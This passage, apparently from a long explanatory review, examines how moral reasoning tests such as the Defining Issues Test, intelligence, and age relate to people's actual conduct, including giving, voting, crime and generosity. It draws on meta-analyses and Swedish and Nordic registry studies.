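The considerations fall into three groups that roughly match Kohlberg's stages. Personal-interest items (Stages 2 and 3) concern what the people in the story and those close to them could gain or lose. Items about maintaining norms (Stage 4) concern law, duty and social order. Postconventional items (Stages 5 and 6) appeal to ideals that everyone affected could share and debate.

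The test is traditionally scored by the P score, the percentage of ranking points that go to postconventional items. A participant's first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. Suppose that for the Heinz story someone ranks a postconventional item first, "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld" second, a loving husband's natural wish to save his wife third, and another postconventional item fourth. The postconventional items get 4 + 1 = 5 of the 10 points. The original test has six stories, for a total of 60 points, and a person who gives 21 of them to postconventional items has a P score of 35.

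A newer index, N2, combines the rankings with the ratings. People get a higher N2 score if they also rate the postconventional items well above the personal-interest ones, so the score reflects both rejecting simple reasons and preferring sophisticated ones.

Kohlberg teased the researchers who used the test, saying it reminded him of alchemy. Rest and colleagues replied that interviews were less trustworthy than he thought, because people often cannot explain how they reach a judgment. They pointed out that interviewees sounded like Rawls in Kohlberg's reports and like feminists in those of his critic Carol Gilligan. Postconventional thinking is also much less rare on the test than in the interviews, because the test asks people to recognize a good argument and interviews ask them to produce one. Recognizing is easier, just as it is easier to pick an old phone number from a list than to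 remember it.

People taking multiple-choice tests can answer carelessly or pick whatever sounds impressive. Researchers screen for this, but the screening can exclude many participants. For *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) gave 200 students the original test and a revised version. The traditional checks eliminated 46 students, while new checks eliminated only eight.

Rest's group also gave up Kohlberg's image of development as a staircase. They thought people use several kinds of reasoning at once, in proportions that change as they develop. Studies have not always found even this looser ordering. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein's *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* repeated an earlier analysis with 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence that the stages came in a specific order. Its adults were more representative than those in the earlier study, so the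 neat order found in that study may have depended on who took part.

### Education, intelligence and verbal ability

Scores on the test rise steeply with education. The table shows the averages from the *DIT2* study, after the researchers removed unreliable answers.

| Education | P score, original test | N2 score, revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| First weeks of college | 28.7 | 30.6 |
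| End of college | 33.7 | 40.4 |
| Graduate or professional school | 53.9 | 53.3 |

The P score correlated at .62 with level of education and .52 with age, but the older students were also better educated, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of education from that of age. In larger samples that range from junior high school students to people with PhDs, education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores.

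Some of this must be selection, since those who reach graduate school already differed from their classmates. But the same people's scores also rise over time. Across a dozen studies with 755 students, scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and last years of college, a large gain. Students would have matured in those years anyway, and a ten-year study found that people who never went to college improved too.

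Kohlberg expected moral reasoning to be moderately related to intelligence, because the higher stages require a person to keep more viewpoints in mind at once. Some psychologists suspected a much closer relation. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. These teenagers scored higher on the test than their average peers, and even higher than college freshmen four to five years older. Their superior verbal ability appeared to account for this advantage, and none of the other psychological traits studied did. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence that the test measures anything distinct from verbal ability.

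Verbal ability would help because the items are deliberately short fragments of arguments, and participants have to fill in the rest. A bright 13-year-old who reads a great deal may recognize the start of an argument about rights without ever having had to weigh anyone's rights seriously. The same could be true of the language models that researchers have since tested on such dilemmas.

Rest's group replied with a review, led by Stephen Thoma, of more than 20 studies. It found that scores on the test still predicted what they should, including behavior and political opinions, after the researchers controlled for verbal ability or general intelligence. This is the right kind of evidence, because two traits can be closely related and still have different consequences.

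However, this reply is weakened by the fact that statistical adjustment removes only as much verbal ability as the verbal test captures. If a researcher adjusts for scores on a short vocabulary quiz, for example, some differences in verbal ability remain, and these may account for part of what looks like moral judgment. Sanders and colleagues also explained why gifted teenagers score high, while Thoma's review covered what the scores predict across many kinds of people. Both could be right if verbal ability is the main reason some people get high scores early and the scores also reflect something else.

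Another suspicion is that the test measures political views. The psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues argued in 1983 that postconventional reasoning is just liberal ideology. The *DIT2* study included a questionnaire on civil liberties, such as free speech and the rights of accused people. N2 scores on the revised test correlated at .50 with support for these liberties, and at .51 after the researchers adjusted for religious fundamentalism and for how conservative the students considered themselves. The correlation for the original P score fell from .48 to .40 after the same adjustments. The test therefore measures more than whether people call themselves liberal, but it is less clear that it measures moral maturity, since a questionnaire about civil liberties is itself closely related to politics.

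### Whether better moral reasoning predicts better conduct

A person may reason very well about the Heinz dilemma and still cheat on their taxes. Psychologists use the term "judgment-action gap" for the difference between what people judge to be right and what they do. In Myers and Everett's terms, it is a gap between moral competence and what moral motivation would lead a person to do.

The first major review of the evidence was *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, by Augusto Blasi (1980). It covered research on delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behavior. Overall, people with more mature moral reasoning tended to behave better, but Blasi warned that this finding needed to be qualified in each area. The evidence was clearest for delinquency and weaker for honesty and altruism. Blasi found little evidence that people with postconventional reasoning resisted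 social pressure better than others when they had to act.

Rest and colleagues cite a later review of the Defining Issues Test in which 32 of 47 measures of behavior had a statistically significant relation to test scores. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. But counting significant results does not show how strong the relation is. That requires a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies.

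*Association between moral cognition, moral emotion and prosocial behavior* (Shang and Su, 2020) pooled 39 results from 9,960 children and adults. The average correlation between moral reasoning and prosocial behavior was .22, almost the same as the .23 in an earlier Chinese meta-analysis by Wu and Liu. At that level, if two people are picked at random, the one with more mature moral reasoning has about a 57% chance of also being the more helpful. The correlation was at least as high in unpublished studies (.27) as in published ones (.21), so journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't explain it.

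The correlation was .33 among adults and .19 among adolescents, but there were only eight results for adults, so the difference could be due to chance. Some of the studies held age, sex or general cognitive ability constant. Their results were not noticeably different from the rest, which is modest evidence that intelligence is not the whole explanation.

The figure is similar for people who have already broken the law. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral reasoning were less likely to offend again, with a correlation of .20.

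These correlations are real but weak, and a shared cause such as upbringing could account for them. Even within a test, people's choices don't always match the reasons they rate as important. Someone taking the Defining Issues Test may rate upholding the law as extremely important and then recommend that Heinz steal the drug. Rest's group scores how well each person's choices fit their ratings, and finds a better fit among people who clearly prefer one kind of reasoning.

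### Emotions and moral identity

If reasoning explains only a little of people's conduct, feelings may explain some of the rest. The two can be separate in young children. Children of four or five understand that it is wrong to push another child off a swing, yet they expect the child who does it to feel happy about getting the swing. This finding, which developmental psychologists call the happy victimizer phenomenon, suggests that children learn a rule some time before breaking it bothers them.

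Shang and Su found that moral emotions, such as guilt, correlated at .27 with prosocial behavior, which was not significantly higher than the correlation for moral reasoning. Among adolescents the gap was wider (.33 for emotions against .19 for reasoning) and came close to significance. Van Vugt and colleagues studied offenders and found that moral reasoning correlated more strongly than moral emotion with not reoffending. The correlation for emotion was only .11. The measures of reasoning and emotion also overlap. Shang and Su point out that people bring their feelings to a dilemma, and that they have to think in order to say how guilty someone would feel.

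Blasi proposed that the judgment-action gap could be explained by moral identity, meaning how central being moral is to a person's self-image. Someone who regards honesty as part of who they are would feel untrue to themselves if they lied, which gives them a motive to do what they judge right. *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between the two. The correlation was about the same for helping others, behaving ethically and avoiding antisocial behavior.

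Moral identity is thus no better a predictor than moral reasoning, and Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that it is no better than other psychological traits. The figure may also be too high. It was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, where people who like to think of themselves as good can claim both a moral character and good deeds. It was lowest in studies that measured identity indirectly or used an experiment to bring it to mind.

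Moral identity could still improve predictions of conduct based on moral reasoning. If each correlates at .22 with good conduct and the two are unrelated to each other, a prediction that uses both would correlate with conduct at about .31. If they correlate at .30 with each other, the combined correlation would be only about .27. The theory could therefore be right, but even the higher figure leaves about 90% of the variation in conduct unexplained. To find out how much identity adds, researchers need to measure reasoning, identity and behavior in the same people, because averages from separate sets of studies cannot show this.

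The remaining variation may come from a person's circumstances rather than some deeper trait. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* argues that rational deliberation is rarely the only influence on a moral act. Whether someone stops to help may also depend on who is watching, how late they are and what their friends would do.

### Care, culture and intuition

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that he had built a theory of human development from interviews with boys. She argued that women more often think about moral problems in terms of care and relationships, and that Kohlberg's system places such thinking at only Stage 3.

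If the scoring were biased in this way, women should score lower than men, but they don't on the Defining Issues Test, where sex accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in scores. *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults* (1984) followed 61 people for two years and found that women scored higher than men, and that their verbal ability accounted for the difference.

This answers the charge of unfair scores but not Gilligan's deeper point that the theory leaves out much of morality. Rest and colleagues largely concede this point. They distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and fairness between strangers, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with in person. They say Kohlberg's approach is mainly useful for macromorality. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence about someone's views on the rights of suspects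 than about whether they visit a friend in the hospital. This may be one reason the scores correlate so weakly with everyday helping.

Kohlberg also claimed that almost everyone in every culture goes through the stages in the same order. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed studies from many countries and found the lower stages nearly everywhere. Postconventional reasoning was rare and appeared mostly among urban and middle-class people. One explanation is that complex societies give people more practice reconciling conflicting views. Another is that Kohlberg mistook the ideals of Western liberal philosophers for the endpoint of human development.

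Rest's group responded to this objection by making weaker claims. They treat similarity between cultures as an empirical question, and they no longer define the highest level by Rawls's philosophy. Under their definition, conservative, communitarian and libertarian thinkers can all be postconventional. A moral view that appeals to God's will and puts it beyond question still does not qualify, however carefully a believer works out its implications. That decision is defensible, since people of different faiths need some common basis for argument. But it is a moral judgment by the people who designed the test, and it lowers the scores of devout people for reasons unrelated to their ability to think.

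In 2001, Jonathan Haidt challenged the whole idea of measuring moral reasoning. He argued that people usually judge by quick, emotional intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He described interviews about disgusting but harmless acts. In one story, a brother and sister secretly sleep together once, use contraception and are glad they did. Most people said this was wrong. When the interviewer showed that their reasons did not fit the story, many gave up the reasons but kept the verdict. If moral judgment normally works this way, Kohlberg's interviews measured skill at justifying conclusions that people had already reached.

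The Defining Issues Test is less exposed to this criticism than the interviews. Rest and colleagues had already argued that people have little access to their own mental processes, and their test only requires participants to recognize which considerations matter, though those preferences may well be intuitive. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom questioned how separate intuition and reasoning are. In a 2003 reply to Haidt, they argued that people shape their later intuitions by thinking things through in advance and by choosing what to expose themselves to. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading an argument, for example, may later feel immediate disgust at meat. Haidt accepted that reasoning sometimes changes a judgment, most often when the arguments come from someone else.

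## Intelligence and moral conduct in public records and surveys

Moral reasoning, moral emotions and moral identity each predict good conduct only weakly, with correlations of about .2. Researchers can also check directly whether people who do well on intelligence tests behave better. The largest studies of this kind come from the Nordic countries, where government records link men's test scores at about age 18 to their later donations, votes and convictions. These records don't depend on what people say about themselves, but they include only conduct that a government has reason to record.

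### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) uses Swedish records on 1.2 million people, nearly all of them men born between 1951 and 1979. Sweden required men to enlist for military service, and over 90% of the men born each year did so, usually at 18 or 19. They took tests of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. High scorers got more attractive positions in the service, so the men had a reason to try.

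The two economists then looked up what the same men did decades later. A man counted as a donor if he gave at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Charities, not the donors, reported these gifts to the tax agency, so intelligent men were not overrepresented among donors simply because they were better at claiming tax reductions. The voting data came from the 2009 European Parliament election, when turnout was only 45.5%. A man counted as having an eco-friendly car if someone in his household owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015.

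The table shows how much more common each behavior was with one standard deviation (15 IQ points) more ability. The relative increases for all men come from the published article. The percentage-point figures and the twin comparison come from a 2023 draft by Elinder and Erixson, which gave almost the same relative increases for all men (41%, 30% and 14%). The approximate shares and the correlations follow from the draft's other numbers.

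| | Gave to charity | Voted | Had an eco-friendly car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all men | 17% | 43% | 12% |
| Increase in percentage points | 7.1 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| Relative increase | 40% | 31% | 14% |
| Correlation with ability | .19 | .26 | .05 |
| Relative increase when comparing twins (draft) | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Relative and absolute increases are both useful here. The 40% relative increase among the men was a change from about 17 donors in 100 to about 24. Among the roughly 3,000 women who volunteered for service, the share who donated rose by 6.8 percentage points per standard deviation, almost as much as among the men. This was a relative increase of only 22%, because about 31% of the women were donors to begin with.

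Intelligence predicted giving about as well as moral reasoning predicts prosocial behavior in general (a correlation of .22), but it hardly predicted who had an eco-friendly car. Giving, voting and having an eco-friendly car all became more common at every step of the nine-point ability scale. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest, and more than three times as likely to vote.

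Elinder and Erixson claim only that these acts have a prosocial side, not that they are mainly prosocial. A man may vote for lower taxes on himself or buy an ethanol car because the fuel is cheap. The records also leave out most everyday kindness, such as driving a neighbor to the hospital, and less intelligent people may do as much of this or more. A small survey of 581 of the men gives some evidence of a broader pattern. Those who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic, though people may flatter themselves in such ratings.

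### What the twin comparison removes

Intelligent men are more likely to have had educated parents and to have grown up in good neighborhoods, either of which could have made them generous. The draft therefore compared the brothers in 5,890 pairs of male twins, who had the same parents and usually the same home and school.

In 70% of the pairs, the brothers' scores differed by at least one point on the nine-point scale. When the analysis ignored which twins were brothers, one standard deviation more ability was associated with rates of giving that were 7.6 percentage points higher and rates of voting that were 12.9 points higher, similar to the results for the whole population. When each twin was compared with his brother, these differences fell to 4.7 and 4.8 points. Family background therefore seems to explain more of the link between ability and voting than of the link between ability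 and giving.

The published version differs somewhat from the draft. It used 5,786 pairs, and background explained about half of the original association (Petrova, 2026, *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*). The links with giving and voting remained, but the link with cars was no longer statistically significant. That link was barely significant in the draft, so the 13% in the table is weak evidence.

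The twins in this comparison may differ in more than intelligence. The draft paper identified twins as men with the same parents who were born in the same quarter of a year, so the pairs include fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. One twin may also have had a serious illness or a better teacher, which could affect both his score and his later conduct. The paper adjusted for a psychologist's rating of each man's emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility, but had no measure of empathy. The psychologist's rating made no difference to giving or voting once ability was held constant.

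Random errors in test scores can also hide a real effect when twins are compared, but the draft's correction for these errors gave nearly identical results. There is therefore fairly good evidence that intelligence itself contributes to giving and voting, although roughly half of the raw association comes from something else.

### Income and education

Income did not explain the association between intelligence and donating in the Swedish data, even though intelligent people tend to earn more. *Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025) reports similar evidence for voting, from a comparison of Swedish identical twins who differed in wealth. Wealthy people voted more often, but the study could not detect any effect of the wealth itself.

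The evidence on education is harder to interpret. Adjusting the twin comparison for education, income, marriage and children barely changed the estimates in the draft, but education mattered more in the published version. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* quotes Erixson as saying education plays an important role, while intelligence also has an independent influence.

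Almén, Elinder and colleagues tested whether education makes people more civic-minded by studying reforms that lengthened compulsory schooling in Sweden and other European countries. Most of the reforms added one or two years and revised the curriculum to produce more responsible citizens. Their effects on voting, charitable giving and blood donation were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even fairly small benefits.

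One explanation is that people who stay in education differ from those who leave. *Learning to give*, a study of siblings in Wisconsin, found that both genes and a shared upbringing contribute to the association between education and prosocial behavior. Another explanation is that the benefit comes from university, which the reforms did not directly provide. University students spend years among people who expect each other to vote, and an extra year of school at 15 may have no such effect.

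### Intelligence and crime

Criminal records provide evidence about harmful conduct. According to the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime*, offenders average 8 to 10 IQ points below other people, and the correlation between IQ and crime is about −.20, which is as weak as the correlations between intelligence and good conduct.

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) linked the cognitive test scores at enlistment of 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975 with their convictions for violent crime through 2009. Among the full brothers in the data, 6.6% had at least one such conviction, and they had scored on average 0.72 standard deviations lower than the brothers without one.

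Intelligent men might have fewer convictions because they grew up in richer or more stable homes. Adjusting for family income, a single mother and the size of the town hardly changed the result, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that low intelligence causes crime. Comparing brothers changed it much more:

| Comparison | Change in propensity for each point on the nine-point scale |
|---|---|
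| Unrelated men | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

The numbers come from a probit model, which treats each man as having an underlying propensity to violence and predicts a conviction if that propensity passes a threshold. In a group where 6.6% have a conviction, a change of −0.19 lowers the rate to about 4.5%, and a change of −0.10 lowers it to about 5.4%. One point on the scale is half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points.

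Part of the drop from −0.19 to −0.10 comes from errors in the test scores. Suppose family background plays no part at all. If *R* is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, and *s* is the correlation between brothers' scores, the expected result between brothers is the ordinary result multiplied by

(1 − *s*/*R*) / (1 − *s*)

Full brothers' scores correlated at .49. With 20% random error, *R* is .80 and the multiplier is about 0.76, so we would expect −0.14 between brothers from error alone. Frisell and colleagues think the test was probably at least this reliable, so error cannot explain the whole drop to −0.10. Factors that brothers share must explain the rest, and the ordinary adjustment for income and family type missed most of them.

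Even the result for full brothers does not prove that lower intelligence causes violence. Impulsiveness, for instance, is about as heritable as intelligence, so brothers would differ in it to a similar degree. If less intelligent brothers also tend to be more impulsive, their impulsiveness could be causing the violence.

The association appears in other countries and for other crimes. Galloway and Pudney (2011), in *Initiation into crime*, followed Norwegian men born from 1977 to 1981. At its peak, the risk of a first criminal charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest, depending on the type of crime. The gap was widest for theft and violence and narrowest for alcohol and drug offenses. Controlling for detailed information about the men's families reduced the gap only slightly.

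Galloway and Pudney show that such a gap can arise even if everyone makes equally sensible decisions. In their model, a teenager weighs the money from a crime against the chance of getting caught, and a criminal record lowers what he can earn later. A boy who could become an engineer has more to lose than one who can expect only low-paid work. If this explains the gap, the intelligent boy's honesty depends on his prospects, and he might steal if he had none. A language model has no career to lose, so this cause has no obvious counterpart in one.

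*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* found that among Finnish men born in 1987, crime fell as intelligence rose. The decline was mostly a straight line but curved somewhat at the very lowest and highest levels of intelligence. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams writes that the data cover more than 20,000 men and their offenses between the ages of 15 and 21. The decline leveled off among the most intelligent men, and for some measures it may have reversed slightly.

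### Offenders who avoid detection

A criminal record requires an arrest, and most crimes do not lead to one. In *The Dark Figure of Delinquency* (Minkler, Bonner and colleagues, 2022), 253 young people whom courts had placed in residential care reported more than 25 offenses for every contact with the police. If intelligent offenders are better at avoiding arrest, they will look more law-abiding in the records than they are.

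Suppose 10% of men steal, whatever their intelligence. If the police catch 40% of the less intelligent thieves but only 20% of the more intelligent ones, the records will show thefts by 4% of the less intelligent men and 2% of the more intelligent, so the less intelligent men will seem twice as likely to steal. The police would have to catch the least intelligent offenders at least six times as often as the most intelligent for detection alone to produce the Norwegian gap.

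Intelligence may help people avoid arrest. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found that Americans with higher verbal scores were more likely to escape arrest for crimes they had committed. But *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who had a police record with others who had broken the law but had no record. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored below children who had not broken the law. The encyclopedia article also reports an association between intelligence and self-reported offenses, though it is weaker than the one with official records. Differences in who gets caught therefore probably exaggerate the link between intelligence and crime but don't fully explain it.

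The link between intelligence and arrest also depends on the type of crime. In *Examining the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Arrest*, Altikriti (2023) analyzed two American samples and found that higher intelligence was linked to a lower chance of arrest through aggressive offenses but a higher chance through property offenses. These opposite links partly cancel out in studies that combine all offenses. The Norwegian data also left out some white-collar crime, which usually requires a fairly responsible job. A study of burglary and assault could therefore miss much of the harm that intelligent people do.

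For *High-IQ Crime*, the criminologist Oleson asked people about offenses they had committed. A group of 465 with an average IQ of 148.7 reported more offenses than a group of 756 with an average of 115.4. The survey shows that very intelligent people can commit serious crimes. One member of the first group, an imprisoned former management consultant, had robbed his first bank at 43. But the survey doesn't show that exceptional intelligence leads to crime, because Oleson recruited the first group from a high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons. The prisoners had already offended, and people who join a high-IQ society may be unusual in other ways.

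### Moral values, trust and prejudice

If intelligent people give more and commit fewer crimes, one might expect them to care more about morality. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found the opposite in two studies with 1,320 participants in total. They used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on a few basic intuitions. It measures how strongly people endorse six of these:

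- care and equality, which the theory calls individualizing because they protect individuals
- proportionality (rewards according to what people contribute), loyalty, authority and purity, which it calls binding because they hold groups together

More intelligent people endorsed all six moral foundations less strongly. The coefficients in the two studies, which one can read much like correlations, were −.24 and −.25 for the binding foundations and −.19 and −.18 for the individualizing ones. Zakharin and Bates had preregistered the second study, so the close match between the two is good evidence that the pattern is real among British volunteers. The pattern did not differ between men and women.

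*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the morality suppression model, which this result supports and which holds that analytical thinking weakens the quick emotional reactions behind moral intuitions. A less worrying reading is that intelligent people think of more exceptions. Someone who considers whether loyalty to a corrupt employer is a virtue may agree only moderately that loyalty matters, and still be a loyal friend. People also differ in how readily they agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and if less intelligent people agree more readily, they would score higher on all six foundations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people's answers with their behavior.

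In other surveys, intelligent people appear more caring. Tyshko (2020), in *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*, reports on a study in which they behaved prosocially more often, apparently because they had more empathy and a more developed moral identity. This conflicts with their lower scores for care in Britain, unless agreeing that compassion is a virtue is quite different from feeling it.

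Trust is another attitude that makes cooperation easier. In Dawson's UK study of 24,140 people, more intelligent people trusted others more, but the link was about half as strong among those who grew up disadvantaged. A clever child in a neighborhood where people often cheat each other may correctly learn to be suspicious.

Studies of hostility towards other groups have also had mixed results. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* found, in two British data sets with 15,874 people, that those with lower general intelligence in childhood expressed more racism as adults, largely because they held more conservative views. Yet Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, found that people with higher cognitive ability expressed more hostility towards political opponents. Intelligent people may be less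 hostile to some groups without being less hostile overall. More of their friends and colleagues would condemn a racist remark than would object to contempt for the other party.

### Harmful traits and sacrificial dilemmas

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples in *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* to test whether intelligence goes with a harmful personality. They found no consistent relation between general intelligence and any of the dark triad traits, which are narcissism, Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others) and psychopathy.

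*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019), a later meta-analysis that covered psychopathy in more detail, found a correlation of −.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. If two people are chosen at random, the more intelligent one has about a 48% chance of being the more psychopathic, so intelligence barely predicts whether someone is callous.

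Psychopathy also cannot explain much of the association between intelligence and crime. Its correlation with intelligence is −.07, so even if it correlated at .40 with crime, it would account for only about −.03 (−.07 × .40) of the total correlation of −.20. Poor prospects, impulsiveness and a greater chance of being caught are more likely explanations.

The villain's other typical trait is cold calculation. Researchers measure something like it with sacrificial dilemmas, in which people judge whether one should kill one person to save several, for instance by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley that would otherwise hit five others. Saying yes is a consequentialist judgment, one based on the act's results. According to the dual-process model of moral judgment, deliberate reasoning leads people to this answer and emotion leads them away from it, so one might expect more intelligent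 people to choose it more often.

*Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) combined three studies with 675 people and found a correlation of −.02 between intelligence and a preference for consequentialist judgments. With that many people, the margin of error is about .08 either way, so a correlation as large as .2 is very unlikely. Earlier research had linked these judgments to how much people engage in thinking, so being inclined to think a problem through may matter more here than being good at it.

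Philosophers disagree about which answer is right, so this null result shows only that intelligent people do not lean towards one side. It is not evidence that intelligence makes no difference to how moral people are.

### Why the results can all hold

People's behaviour, the values they endorse and their callousness are separate outcomes, so a man can vote in every election and give 200 kronor a month to a children's charity while caring little about loyalty or purity and being rather vain. The correlations between intelligence and these outcomes are also too weak to show how the outcomes relate to one another. If intelligence correlates at .19 with giving and at −.19 with endorsing care, giving and endorsing care could still have a strong positive correlation, no correlation or a negative one.

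The recorded acts also require some competence. To vote in a European election, a person has to know when it is and have some idea what the parliament does. *Verbal IQ predicts political participation and liberal attitudes* (Dolan, 2024) reports that verbal ability predicts voting and civic engagement about twice as strongly as nonverbal ability, and this need for competence may be why. Two people could care equally about their country, and the better reader would still be more likely to vote. In laboratory games, the rules are explained to everyone and giving takes no planning. The draft by Elinder and Erixson lists studies of such games with negative, positive and null results for intelligence.

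Social norms could account for much of the rest. Swedes generally approve of giving, voting and cleaner cars, and intelligent people may learn faster what those around them approve of, or may spend more time with people who do these things. What they learn would then depend on where they live. PsyPost (2026) describes a study of parents in which higher intelligence strongly predicted rejecting traditional norms among those who had attended college, and the link was stronger with more years of schooling. If norms are the main explanation, intelligent people in a society that admired cruelty might be crueler than average, and the Swedish figures would reflect Swedish norms as much as intelligence. Elinder and Erixson's comparison of twins cannot test this, since both brothers grew up with the same norms. A comparison of countries with different norms could test it, if it used records of conduct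 and not only what people say they value.

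## Whether age, experience and expertise make people act better

If what people learn over a lifetime improves their conduct, older people, therapists and ethics professors should behave better than others, but the evidence that they do is weak. Intelligent people may give and vote more partly because they learn sooner what others approve of, and older people have had longer to learn it. Therapists and ethics professors spend their careers on personal problems or moral questions. Older people give away more money than younger people, but they don't clearly help more in other ways. Clinical psychologists score higher on a wisdom test than other professionals, but that doesn't show that they act better. Ethics professors behave much like other professors.

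### Age and generosity

Most studies of age and generosity involve money. In the dictator game, for example, a participant receives some money and decides how much to give to someone else. Sparrow, Swirsky and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies that compared people aged 60 or above with people aged 35 or below. On average, the older groups were more altruistic by 0.61 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen older person has about a 67% chance of being more altruistic than a randomly chosen younger one.

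Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?*, pooled 46 studies and found a difference only half as large, 0.31 standard deviations. They had also included kind acts with mixed motives, such as hoping for a favor in return. The difference depended on the kind of behavior:

| Behavior | Studies | Older minus younger, in standard deviations | Chance that the older person scores higher |
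|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing money or goods | 26 | 0.53 | 65% |
| Helping with a task | 11 | 0.11 | 53% |
| Several kinds at once | 7 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Comforting | 1 | −0.20 | 44% |

Only the difference in sharing was statistically significant. Old and young participants were about equally willing to help put together a pamphlet for a charity. In a Swiss study, older people were less willing than younger ones to donate their time.

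Li and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the true differences may be smaller. *Age differences in prosociality across the adult lifespan* (2024) is less exposed to this problem, because about half of its 120 samples came from open data sets, most of them unpublished. It covers 103,829 people and shows small increases in prosociality with age, in both behavior and self-reports. Middle-aged people were more prosocial than young people but did not differ from old people. Whatever makes people more generous therefore seems to act mostly before old age.

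### Wealth, birth cohort and loyalty to one's own group

Wealth could explain why older people are more generous than younger people with money but not with time. A retired person with savings gives up less by handing over $10 than a student does. According to TU Dresden's *Are we more prosocial in old age?* (2024), the age difference is particularly strong in studies with financial incentives, which fits this explanation.

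Direct tests of whether income explains the age difference are inconclusive. Sparrow and colleagues found that income did not significantly change the size of the difference. Li and colleagues found a difference of 0.41 in nine studies where older participants had higher incomes, and a non-significant 0.25 in four studies where incomes were similar. With only four studies, the margin of error ran from −0.21 to 0.70, which is too wide to show that the age difference disappears when incomes are equal. In the only study where the older people were poorer, they were also less prosocial (−0.20). But this appears to be the same study as the one on comforting, because the two results are identical, so it is weak evidence about the effect of income.

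Some studies also compared students, who may have come for course credit or pay, with older people who volunteered. People who volunteer for research may be unusually generous for their age.

Other evidence suggests that wealth is not the whole explanation. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* reports only a slight link between wealth and prosocial behavior, so only a very large gap in wealth would produce a difference of half a standard deviation. *The effect of conversation on altruism* cites a study in which older adults were willing to make more physical effort than younger adults to benefit someone else, and having more savings doesn't make physical effort easier.

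Cutler, Nitschke and colleagues (2021) report one of the largest surveys in *Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior*. In April and May 2020 they asked 46,576 people in 67 countries to imagine receiving a typical day's wage and to divide it between themselves, a charity providing medical support for COVID-19 in their own country, and a similar charity working worldwide.

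On average, people gave away about half the money. The share they gave was only about 1.6 percentage points higher for each additional 16 years of age, or roughly 5 points higher at age 70 than at 20. This effect is much weaker than in the pooled laboratory studies. It remained after Cutler and colleagues adjusted for how wealthy people felt and, in five countries, for their monthly income. But income is an imperfect measure of wealth in old age, because many retired people have low incomes and large savings.

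The small overall increase combines two opposite trends. With each additional 16 years of age, donations to the national charity rose by about 2.5% of the sum, while donations to the international one fell by about 1.5%. Older people also scored higher on a measure of in-group preference, which included national identity and belief in their country's superiority, and this explained part of the pattern. Older people gave significantly more to the national charity in 27 of the 47 countries with large enough samples, but significantly less in India, Turkey and Iraq.

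Loyalty to their own country thus helps explain whom older people are generous to. Whether older people behaved better in this survey depends on whether one thinks people should put their compatriots first. Someone who thinks all lives count equally could reasonably conclude that older people were more generous but less impartial.

A birth cohort effect is as hard to rule out here as in the studies of age and wisdom. Older participants may be generous because of how people brought up children in the 1950s, in which case today's students will not become more generous as they age. Sparrow acknowledged this limitation in an interview for PsyPost's *Older adults exhibit more altruism than younger adults, meta-analysis finds*. Similar results in many countries make it unlikely that one country's customs explain the difference, but they do not show whether it comes from aging or upbringing.

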